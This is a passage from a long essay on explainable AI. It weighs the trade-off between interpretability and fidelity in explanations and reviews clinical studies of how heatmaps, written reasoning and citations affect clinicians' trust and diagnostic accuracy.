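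The hospital could discard its network and use a short list of rules to make the predictions. The rules would then describe the task model perfectly, because they would be the task model, but they might be less accurate about patients. Suppose the network correctly predicts whether a patient will return in 850 of 1,000 cases, and three rules trained directly on past returns do so in 835. Switching to the rules would mean 15 more wrong predictions per 1,000 patients. The hospital should check the old surrogate rules' accuracy on patients before reusing them, because the analyst fitted those to the network's outputs rather than to actual returns.

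The cost in accuracy varies, and sometimes there is none. Markus and colleagues advise developers always to train an interpretable model for comparison, and to prefer it when a complex one does no better. They cite work by Caruana and colleagues, who predicted deaths from pneumonia and readmissions within 30 days with a *generalized additive model*. Such a model adds up a separate curve for each input:

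$$g(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$$

Caruana and colleagues also added terms for pairs of inputs. A doctor can look at each curve on its own, and the model predicted better than the other interpretable options, rule lists and logistic regression. Markus and colleagues note that where explanation does require giving up accuracy, doing so may itself be unethical, and that in some experiments people preferred the more accurate system in health care.

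Nobody can replace a language model with three rules. Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, tried to build interpretability into one from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. They then placed a concept module just before the model's final step, so that the score of each possible next token is an exact sum. In outline,

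$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i c_i \,(e_i^{\top} W_y) + r^{\top} W_y$$

where $c_i$ is how active concept $i$ is, $e_i$ is its direction, $W_y$ holds the final weights for token $y$, and $r$ is everything that the named concepts don't cover. A user can see which concepts raised a token's score, and can turn one of them down to change the text.

Madsen and colleagues measured how much the concept module reduces performance by training models of many sizes with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The reduction was small and did not grow with scale, and larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and sent more of each prediction through them. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The comparison with and without the module is the better evidence, since the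 open models also differ in their data and training. It contradicts the view that interpretability must reduce performance more as models grow, at least for this kind of interpretability and up to this size.

The design makes only the last step exact. The formula shows how the active concepts produced the score, but not how the billions of parameters before them determined which concepts were active. It also does not guarantee that a concept's label matches what its direction does, or that the remainder $r$ is small for a given token.

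Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about this kind of gap in their paper on faithful interpretation. They argue that developers should provide evidence when they call a model "inherently interpretable", and that such a model needs the same fidelity tests as any post-hoc method. The text classifiers in their later paper show why, since the component that selected the words could already have made the decision. The warning applies fully to a model with only one readable part, but has less force for a short list of rules, because anyone can read the entire computation.

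### What each kind of explanation guarantees

Markus and colleagues went through the main kinds of explanation and asked which parts of interpretability and fidelity each one has by construction. Where a kind of explanation lacks such a guarantee, they looked for a general metric. Their results, from 2020, are:

| Explanation | Clarity | Parsimony | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
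| Intrinsically interpretable model | guaranteed* | metric | guaranteed | guaranteed |
| Global surrogate | guaranteed* | metric | guaranteed | metric |
| Local surrogate | no metric | metric | guaranteed | metric |
| Global attribution | guaranteed | guaranteed** | no metric | metric |
| Local attribution | metric | guaranteed** | no metric | metric |
| Global examples | guaranteed | guaranteed** | no metric | no metric |
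| Local examples, including counterfactuals | no metric | guaranteed** | no metric | no metric |

Claims marked \* hold if the model cannot produce several reasons for one output, as overlapping rules can. Claims marked \*\* hold if people can understand the features or examples themselves.

Surrogates are complete because they are models from which anyone can work out an output, but they may be too long to read. Attributions and examples are short because they contain only a score per feature or a few cases, which is also why nobody can work out the model's other outputs from them. Only an intrinsically interpretable model guarantees both parts of fidelity, and even it may be too large to understand.

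In the table, "metric" means that someone can measure the property, not that the explanation does well on it. For attributions, "no metric" under completeness understates the problem, since Markus and colleagues conclude in their text that attributions are not complete. For counterfactuals, "no metric" under soundness seems too pessimistic, since an analyst can change three admissions to one, run the network again and see whether the patient becomes low-risk.

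Guarantees of completeness are also weaker than they look, because a surrogate's output may be wrong, especially if a doctor uses a local surrogate for a patient very different from the one it was fitted to.

### When a real choice remains

The hospital has several ways to avoid choosing between interpretability and fidelity, and it makes sense to try them first. If a short list of rules predicts returns almost as well as the network, the hospital can use the rules as its model instead. If the doctors only want to know whether postcode affects the score, one tested sentence about postcode can be both readable and true. And if the analyst's rules are not the most faithful ones of their length, a better search may find rules that are more faithful and just as short.

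Letting readers choose how much detail they see also helps. The screen could show two rules, with the other lists a click away, which is close to what Gilpin and colleagues recommend. This works for readers who have time to click, provided the screen also shows everyone else how often the two rules are wrong.

The choice between interpretability and fidelity is unavoidable when the network predicts much better than any simple model, the reader needs to know how the network treats patients in general, and there is time for only one explanation. A hospital printing rules for doctors to read on ward rounds has to choose between two rules that match the network's predictions for 86% of patients and 20 rules that match them for 97% but are a struggle to read.

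## The argument that purpose should decide which property comes first

A doctor on a ward round may be better off with the two rules, even though the list of 20 matches the network more closely. An analyst who is looking for faults in the network may prefer the 20. Markus and colleagues build a general argument on differences like this one, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Interpretability and fidelity are different properties.
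2. A post-hoc explanation of a complex model cannot have both in full.
3. People ask for explanations to verify other qualities of a model, to manage social interaction, or to discover something new.
4. Verification and discovery need fidelity most, while social interaction needs interpretability most.
5. So the reason for wanting an explanation should decide which property comes first.

The hospital's list of 4,201 weights is entirely true but unreadable, which shows that fidelity and interpretability are different properties. The claim that an explanation cannot have both in full holds if the explanation has to cover a whole complex model, but not if a doctor only wants one true sentence about postcode. The claims about people's reasons for wanting an explanation, and about what each reason requires, are easier to dispute.

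The conclusion also assumes, though Markus and colleagues do not say so, that people should choose an explanation by how well it serves their ends. Buchholz (2022) defends this assumption in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from the principle of instrumental rationality that people with a certain end ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that end. He then describes the end by what someone wants explained, to whom and why. Suppose a loan applicant who knows nothing about machine learning asks why the bank rejected her. A detailed account of the system's internal processes would be the wrong means. An applicant who does know the subject might ask the same question and also ask how the system works inside. Her two questions call for different explanations, so the bank needs to know what she is asking as well as who she is.

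### Three reasons for wanting an explanation

Verification here means checking a model for qualities that its accuracy score does not measure. Markus and colleagues list fairness, privacy, security, robustness and whether the model will work on data from elsewhere. They cite interviews in which clinicians wanted to know which features a model had used so they could judge whether those features were appropriate. Social interaction covers the explanations people give each other to reach a shared view of a decision, as when a doctor justifies a treatment to a colleague or a patient. Discovery means learning from the model, for instance by comparing the patterns it has found with existing medical knowledge to get ideas for drugs or clinical trials.

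They argue that verification and discovery need fidelity because both depend on finding the mechanism the model really uses. For social interaction, they draw on Miller's work on how people explain things to each other. People tailor an explanation to the listener and do not necessarily give the most likely one.

That observation supports less than Markus and colleagues conclude from it. A surgeon who tells a patient "the tumour was pressing on a nerve" leaves out nearly everything she knows. The patient doesn't mind the omission, but he would strongly object if there had been no tumour. Everyday explanation therefore gives a reason to sacrifice completeness for the listener's sake, but little reason to sacrifice soundness.

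The list of three reasons also doesn't clearly cover some purposes. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou, 2020) surveys 64 papers and finds that a major motive was to generate trust in models, which is different from verifying that a model deserves trust. Another purpose is to find out what to do next. Buchholz gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. This resembles social interaction, since an institution is justifying itself to a member of the public, but the applicant needs the explanation to be true as well as short. If it is false, she may spend two years raising her income and be refused again.

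### The three-step guide

Markus and colleagues turn the argument into a procedure that developers are supposed to work through with the people who will use the explanations.

1. *How important is explainability compared with predictive performance?* If it is unimportant, the developer should use whichever model predicts best. If interpretability and fidelity are both essential, the developer should build an intrinsically interpretable model, even at some cost in performance. In between, the developer goes on to the next question.
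2. *Does a complex model predict better than an interpretable one?* If not, the interpretable model wins. If the difference is substantial, the developer keeps the complex model and adds a post-hoc explanation.
3. *Does fidelity or interpretability matter more?* For verification or discovery, Markus and colleagues recommend a surrogate model. For social interaction they recommend attributions or examples, including counterfactuals, because these are shorter.

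The developer also has to choose between global and local explanations, and Markus and colleagues think local ones may often suit health care better.

Replacing the hospital's network with short rules would produce 15 more wrong predictions per 1,000 patients. The hospital reaches the third question only if it considers that difference substantial.

Many hospitals would never have to choose between interpretability and fidelity. Markus and colleagues consider fidelity extremely important for checking that a medical system is lawful, ethical and robust, and for that purpose they prefer an interpretable model from the start. The choice therefore arises only where an explanation is useful but not essential, so the general argument applies to fewer cases than it seems to.

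Some of the advice in the third step is also doubtful. Markus and colleagues recommend surrogates for verification because surrogates are complete. But an analyst who wants to know whether the network uses postcode will learn nothing from three rules that leave it out. She would do better to change the postcode in some patients' records, run the network again and report what happened. These results are counterfactuals, which the guide recommends for social interaction. Markus and colleagues do describe the guide as a proposal that others still need to evaluate and perhaps refine.

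### Zhou's version of the argument

Zhou (2004) had already argued in *Rule Extraction* that purpose should settle a conflict between two criteria, though only one of his criteria was the same as in the conflict between interpretability and fidelity. Researchers at the time judged rules extracted from neural networks by four criteria from Andrews and colleagues, including fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility.

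Fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever the network is wrong. If the hospital's network is wrong about 150 patients in 1,000, rules that copy it perfectly will be wrong about the same 150, and rules that are right about every patient will disagree with the network on those 150.

Zhou had met this problem with an algorithm that he and his colleagues published the year before. It produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and rules with high accuracy and moderate fidelity in another. He concluded that the better configuration depends on why someone wants the rules. Someone who wants an accurate and readable system to replace the network should ignore fidelity, because the network is only a tool for finding good rules. Someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy. Zhou thought this person should not even want rules that are more accurate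 than the network, because such rules can't show how the network works.

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, restates the point for modern systems. He agrees with Zhou that there is no coherent halfway position, because a developer will either replace the complex model or keep it.

Zhou's argument is simpler than the one about interpretability and fidelity, because each of his two purposes makes one criterion irrelevant. Comprehensibility matters for both purposes. His argument shows that a purpose can determine which criteria count, but it doesn't show that anyone should ever give up some readability for fidelity, or the reverse. When those two properties conflict, both still matter, and the purpose has to determine how much of each is enough.

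### What people want in six different uses

Surveys are one way to test the claim about what each purpose needs. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and rated how important 12 criteria were for an explanation in up to six uses. The scale ran from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The online workers, who all owned financial assets, completed a training exercise on what each criterion meant and then rated the criteria for an AI that gives investment advice. They skipped the use that involved improving a model, since few had ever built one.

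Three of the criteria are close to properties discussed here. "Faithfulness" meant that the explanation is truthful about how the AI reaches its recommendations, which is roughly soundness. "Completeness" meant that it covers everything the AI uses or carries over to many recommendations. "Comprehensibility" meant that it is easy to understand. The mean ratings were:

| Use | Faithfulness | Comprehensibility | Completeness |
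|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a model | 4.66 | 3.60 | 4.28 |
| Improving a model (experts only) | 4.61 | 3.94 | 3.67 |
| Adjusting how a system behaves | 4.31 | 3.72 | 3.76 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.24 | 4.19 | 4.04 |
| Making a decision with the AI's help | 4.22 | 4.07 | 3.34 |
| Judging what a system can do | 4.10 | 4.24 | 3.45 |

The experts' priorities changed significantly with the use, such as auditing a model or making a decision with it, but not with the application, such as loans or diagnoses. The two groups did not differ significantly in how their priorities changed from one use to another.

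These results partly support Markus and colleagues. For auditing, a clear case of verification, faithfulness was more than a point ahead of comprehensibility. But for learning about the subject, which corresponds to discovery, the gap was only 0.05. Comprehensibility was ahead only for judging what a system can do, by 0.14. No use in the survey quite matches the doctor who has to justify a decision to a patient, so the claim about social interaction is largely untested here.

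Completeness varied most, from 4.28 for auditing to 3.34 for making a decision, while faithfulness never fell below 4.1. One expert remarked that "some omission on details may be beneficial for first-comers" to a system. This fits the surgeon's case. People seem quite willing to let the purpose decide how much an explanation leaves out, but less willing to let it decide whether the explanation is true.

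Liao and colleagues warn that their samples are small and that opinions may not match behaviour. Participants also rated each criterion separately, so they never had to trade faithfulness for comprehensibility. Disclosing the explanation's limitations (4.27 overall) and conveying the AI's certainty (4.20) scored well in every use, though neither criterion belongs to either property. Compactness, which is close to parsimony, ranked near the bottom in almost every use.

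### Fidelity as a minimum

Many researchers would object to trading away fidelity at all. In their position paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues call faithfulness "typically necessary" and rarely sufficient. An explanation that claims to reflect a model has to be consistent with that model before it makes sense to ask whether it is also complete, robust or useful. Their example of why faithfulness isn't enough is a perfectly faithful counterfactual that would require someone to change their age or race.

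The difference between a weight and a minimum has practical consequences. Let $I(e)$ be the share of cases in which doctors apply an explanation $e$ correctly, and $F(e)$ the share in which it agrees with the network. A hospital that treats the two properties as weights picks the explanation with the highest

$$w\,I(e) + (1-w)\,F(e)$$

and its purpose sets $w$. Take the invented figures from before, where two, six and 20 rules agreed with the network for 86%, 92% and 97% of patients, and doctors applied them correctly 99%, 96% and 80% of the time. If the hospital cares mostly about readability and sets $w = 0.75$, the lists score 95.8%, 95.0% and 84.3%, so the two rules win. But those two rules find only 80 of the 150 patients whom the network rates as high-risk. If the hospital instead picks the most readable list that agrees with the network for at least 90% of patients, it gets the six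 rules, which find 115.

If interpretability and fidelity are each given a weight, enough readability can compensate for any amount of error. Requiring a minimum level of fidelity prevents this. It is also the better reading of Markus and colleagues, because their definition of explainability requires both properties.

The purpose can then decide where the minimum lies, and which of the explanations above it is best.

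Moshkovitz and colleagues allow one exception in a footnote, where they say faithfulness may not be required if a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical heatmap, which revealed the model's errors, would serve that user very well.

### Useful falsehoods in science

Philosophers of science have also argued against the demand for fidelity. Physicists often explain the behaviour of a gas with a model in which molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. They know both assumptions are false, but the model still shows why heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure. Philosophers call such deliberate distortions *idealizations*.

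Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI*, argues that methods such as LIME work much like idealized models in science. The simple model that LIME fits around one case misrepresents the original model, just as the ideal gas model misrepresents real gases, and philosophers largely agree that people can gain a high degree of understanding from idealized models. He concludes that an explanation needs neither perfect fidelity nor an algorithm similar to the model's own. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, makes a related reply to Rudin's complaint that explanations of black boxes must be wrong. Science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, so an explanation is not flawed merely because it is false. Sullivan aims to distinguish idealization from deception.

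If they are right, even discovery may not need as much fidelity as Markus and colleagues suppose, since scientists often make discoveries with idealized models. But physicists know a good deal about where the ideal gas model fails. They stop using it when a gas is about to condense, because the attraction between molecules then matters. An analyst who has identified the 130 patients for whom the three rules are wrong similarly knows where the rules fail. A doctor who reads the language model's fluent paragraph about the woman in bed six has no such knowledge, because nobody has established which parts of it are distorted or whether the distortion matters.

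So the comparison with science lowers the fidelity an explanation needs, but adds a requirement to know where the explanation breaks down. Participants in the survey by Liao and colleagues asked for something similar when they rated openness about limitations highly. Analysts have an advantage over physicists here because they can run the network on as many new cases as they like.

Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that explanatory strategies have no well-defined goal until someone says what it means to understand a model or a decision. People want that understanding for verification, social interaction and discovery, and the same distortion might be harmless for one of these purposes but make the explanation useless for another.

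### Whose purpose counts

Markus and colleagues acknowledge that the person who gives an explanation and the person who receives it may want different things. A company may want users to trust its system and so have a reason to hide the system's mistakes, while users want to know about them. They add that the company can soothe users with an explanation that contains no information, or pick whichever explanation suits its goals.

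An argument that starts from purposes faces a serious problem, because if the purpose is to increase trust, a pleasant but false explanation may be the most effective means. Buchholz's principle does not rule this out, since he lists trust as one of the goals and says explicitly that he means epistemic rather than moral norms. The argument therefore needs an extra premise about whose purpose counts. The obvious candidate is the receiver's, because the receiver will act on the explanation and usually cannot check it.

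Developers do not always start there. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. They could name several goals and several audiences:

| Goal of the explanations | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Understanding patterns in data | 20 |
| Enhancing trust | 20 |
| Debugging and improving the model | 18 |
| Complying with regulations | 3 |

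"Enhancing trust" could mean helping users see when a system deserves trust, or just persuading them to use it. The survey doesn't distinguish the two. Fifteen respondents checked whether their explanations were correct by comparing them with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility more than fidelity. Twelve used a quantitative measure, and eight did not check at all. The sample was small and mostly academic, so these figures may not describe companies well.

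### One explanation for several purposes

Another difficulty is that letting the purpose decide gives no clear answer when an explanation has several purposes that favor different properties. The 34 respondents to the same survey named 61 goals between them, nearly two each, and 48 audiences. The hospital's doctors might use the same screen both to catch the network's mistakes and to talk to a patient's family.

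Buchholz points out that the same means can suit two different ends. Suppose the hospital decides that a list is good enough for catching mistakes if it agrees with the network for at least 90% of patients, and good enough for conversation if doctors apply it correctly at least 90% of the time. The two-rule list doesn't agree with the network often enough, and doctors don't apply the 20-rule list correctly often enough, but the six-rule list meets both requirements. If the hospital raised both requirements to 95%, no list would meet both, and it would need a separate explanation for each purpose.

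Separate explanations can contradict each other. If the family hears that the score came from living alone and the doctor's screen attributes it to kidney function, somebody will eventually notice the conflict. Two explanations can both leave things out and still be consistent, as long as everything in each is true. This is another reason to keep soundness fixed and let completeness vary with the purpose.

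### Fidelity to what?

The argument so far has treated fidelity as a single quantity that a purpose can make more or less important. But the purpose also affects what fidelity is. Bewley shows this with *agents*, which are systems that act repeatedly in a changing environment, such as a program that drives a car. The agreement between a surrogate $g$ and an agent $f$ depends on the distribution $D$ of situations in which someone compares them:

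$$F_D(g) = \Pr_{s \sim D}[g(s) = f(s)]$$

An analyst could use the situations that arise when the agent drives, those that arise when the surrogate drives, or only those relevant to her question. The first two sets differ because one different turn of the wheel puts the car in a different place, and the gap grows from there.

Suppose 1% of the situations the agent meets are emergencies, and a surrogate copies its actions in all ordinary situations but in only half of the emergencies. The surrogate's fidelity is 99.5% over the whole drive and 50% in emergencies. It is an excellent explanation for a traffic planner who wants to know how the car usually behaves, but not for an accident investigator, because in emergencies it is no more accurate than choosing between two actions at random.

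Something similar happened in Bewley's earlier work with decision trees that imitated driving programs. The largest trees reached more than 99.9% accuracy on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Bewley also questions a study in which Bastani and colleagues analysed a tree to prove that the original agent was stable and robust. They had trained the tree on the situations that the tree itself encountered, and the agent might encounter quite different ones.

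Shanklin and colleagues' framework leads to the same conclusion for attributions and rationales, because a fidelity score means little until someone specifies what the explanation claims. An analyst who accepts that verification needs fidelity most still has to say which claim about the model she wants to verify and in which cases. The purpose therefore matters more than Markus and colleagues suggested, because it has to determine what to measure before it can determine how high the score should be.

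### Doing without an explanation

According to Buchholz, Krishnan (2020) argues that terms such as "interpretability" lack a precise definition and hide people's real goals, such as safety and non-discrimination. If the hospital wants to know whether its network is unfair to people from poorer postcodes, it can compare the network's error rates across postcodes. It can do this without understanding how the network works, so it doesn't have to choose between interpretability and fidelity.

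Markus and colleagues concede much of this. They say a model can be fair or robust without being explainable, that an explanation cannot guarantee either quality, and that developers can often test for both directly. They recommend testing a model on patients from other hospitals and reporting the quality of the data behind it. They also think an explanation may not be worth producing if a model has little impact or has already worked well in practice.

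Direct tests are limited, though, because someone has to think of them. Caruana and colleagues found that their readable pneumonia model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying, an error they could recognize and correct. A hospital that had never suspected a problem with asthma would have had no reason to test for it. Tests also do little for the other two purposes. A table of error rates won't satisfy a patient who asks why she was kept in hospital, and a scientist looking for a hypothesis has nothing to test yet.

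Krishnan's objection is therefore strongest against using explanations for verification, the purpose for which Markus and colleagues most want fidelity. When an analyst has a specific worry about a model, testing for it directly is usually better. An explanation is useful when she does not know what she is looking for, and it then needs to cover much of the model's behaviour as well as be true.

### Testing the match between purposes and properties

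Researchers could test by experiment whether a purpose needs one property more than another, but few have tried. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 56% claimed to test faithfulness but only 11% claimed to include a study with users. The share with user studies was nearly 20% among related papers from two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language. A language model classified the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 25. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap between 56% and 11% is too large for that to matter much.

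Moshkovitz and colleagues propose treating the value of each property, such as stability or brevity, as a hypothesis about a particular task, and checking it against how well people do that task. They want researchers to stop assuming that such properties are always good.

The hospital could run such a check on the argument itself. It would randomly assign each doctor either the two rules or the 20. Half of each group would look for a fault the developers had planted in a copy of the network. The other half would explain a risk score to a patient, and a researcher would ask the patient what the score was based on and compare the answer with what the network used. If Markus and colleagues are right, the doctors with 20 rules should find the fault more often, and the patients of the doctors with two rules should give more accurate answers. If the same list worked better for both tasks, the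 hospital could use that list whatever its doctors wanted it for.

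## Clinical use: explanations for doctors and patients

Suppose the hospital installs its network on the ward and asks for explanations so that doctors will trust the scores. "Trust" could mean four things here, and each requires something different from an explanation.

A doctor who looks at a patient's readmission risk score has to decide whether to act on it. She needs an explanation that she can read in a minute, that accurately describes how the network scored this patient, and that helps her judge whether the score is right. "High-risk because of three admissions" may be readable and true of the network even if the patient will not be back within 30 days.

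A physician and an analyst can check whether the network uses sound evidence before anyone relies on its scores. They have days for this and can look at thousands of patients, so they can put fidelity ahead of readability. An unfaithful explanation could hide the network's use of postcode. Markus and colleagues describe a study in which LIME indicated that a model for diagnosing early puberty used the hormone measurements doctors consider most important, which is reassuring only if LIME's explanation was faithful to the model.

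When a doctor tells a patient why she is staying in hospital, the reason must be true, but interpretability comes first because she cannot question or accept a reason she does not understand.

An explanation can get doctors to adopt an AI tool without being interpretable or faithful, as long as it convinces them. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* describes a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust and use AI if they perceived its results as explainable. Even if that perception was wrong, they could have been just as willing.

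### Raising trust and calibrating it

Doctors have *calibrated* trust in a model if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of this, which count only the cases where the advice could change the outcome:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{doctor switches to the model's answer}}{\text{doctor wrong at first, model right}}$$

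$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{doctor keeps her own answer}}{\text{doctor right at first, model wrong}}$$

Both should be close to 100%. Average accuracy can rise even if one of them falls. Take 100 invented patients about whom the doctors and the network disagree, where the network is right about 80 and the doctors about 20:

| Explanation | Doctors follow the network when it is right | Doctors overrule it when it is wrong | Correct final decisions |
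|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50 |
| Persuasive | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |
| Calibrating | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation makes doctors follow the network 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy improves because the network is usually right, but they now catch 4 of its 20 mistakes instead of 10. The explanation would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy or trust.

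How much doctors say they trust a model can differ from how much they rely on it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but still relied on it.

### Heatmaps and a biased model

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a model with a known fault. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps on the chest X-ray.

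Some predictions came from reasonably accurate models, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians working without AI were right about 73% of the time. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports most of the changes from that baseline, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) gives the figure for the biased model with explanations:

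| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction alone | Change in accuracy, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so a clinician who read them correctly had a reason to reject the prediction. But ribs lie over the lungs on a chest X-ray, and a coloured patch does not show which of the two the model used. Jabbour concluded that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". These clinicians could not use what the heatmaps showed, so the heatmaps' fidelity did not protect them.

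### Reasons and citations from language models

Written reasons might avoid that problem. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for each of 20 published cases. One group had no help. The others saw output from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

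| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the top choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

If the last column has two figures, the first is for cases where the accompanying text was medically correct and the second is for cases where it was not.

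Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did reject wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw the list of five, but only about as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone. Radiologists also followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning behind it was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were judging the diagnosis by the reasoning.

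Part of the gain came from GPT-4 itself, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. A regression that controlled for this still showed a benefit from the reasoning, but there was no significant effect in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the help mattered more.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) studied citations, rather than reasoning, as explanations. Its system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks, answers a question and shows the passages it cites. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answers, judged whether each cited passage supported them, and kept or changed their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers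 and abandoned 23 right ones.

On Schemmer's two measures they scored 64.3% and 64.6%, which looks fairly balanced. Splitting the decisions by whether the physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer gives a different picture:

| Physician's behaviour | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
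| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

A citation is evidence for an answer and does not describe how the model reached it, so these results concern plausibility more than fidelity. Supportive citations were a useful signal on average, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found one and on 65.8% of the others. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

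The percentages don't establish the cause. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have rated its citations more generously. Only 48 decisions provide evidence about whether physicians resist wrong advice, and no group saw answers without citations. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary the answer's correctness and the citation's quality separately.

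*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared advice with and without written explanations, though not specifically among doctors. Explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode incorrect advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These results are closer to the effect of the persuasive explanation in the invented example than to that of the calibrating one.

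### More trust, little protection

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Explanations raised trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and helped clinical decisions in 23 of 34. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, meaning whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

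In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions even on cases the researchers knew the model had misclassified. Both studies that found an improvement used explanations designed to counter over-reliance. One deliberately added friction to using the AI, and the other set contrasting explanations against each other, as in a court. Ordinary heatmaps and attributions don't add friction or present contrasting explanations.

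Most of this evidence is weak. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. The better studies found little benefit from explanations. When 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and lowered accuracy without changing trust. In the one study of explanations in live use, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with heatmaps, but these did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate.

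Explanations sometimes improve clinicians' accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy cases) from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations did not raise it significantly further. A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a gain among 76 dermatologists, from 79.9% with AI alone to 82.7% with explanations, although 20 of them got worse while 34 improved. Differences in experience may explain some of the variation between studies, since Gaube and colleagues found in 2023 that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly.

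### Finding the disease and explaining the model

Researchers often conflate whether the coloured region of a medical heatmap contains the disease with whether the model relied on that region.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* tested location. Three radiologists marked the lesions on 912 images, and the researchers measured how well each heatmap matched the marks by *intersection over union*:

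$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both the heatmap region and the lesion}}{\text{area inside either one}}$$

The average IoU was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. The radiologists' accuracy also rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw the heatmaps, but they had already read the same scans once without the heatmaps, so some of the gain may be practice. Neither result tests fidelity, since a tool that outlined lesions without using the model could have achieved the same IoU.

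*Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* describes a mammogram with cancer that the model gave a cancer probability of only 0.087, even though its heatmap overlapped the cancer. The heatmap may have been faithful to the model, correctly showing where it found what little evidence it had. But a radiologist who saw the lesion highlighted could easily think that the model had recognized it, when the score was close to a negative result.

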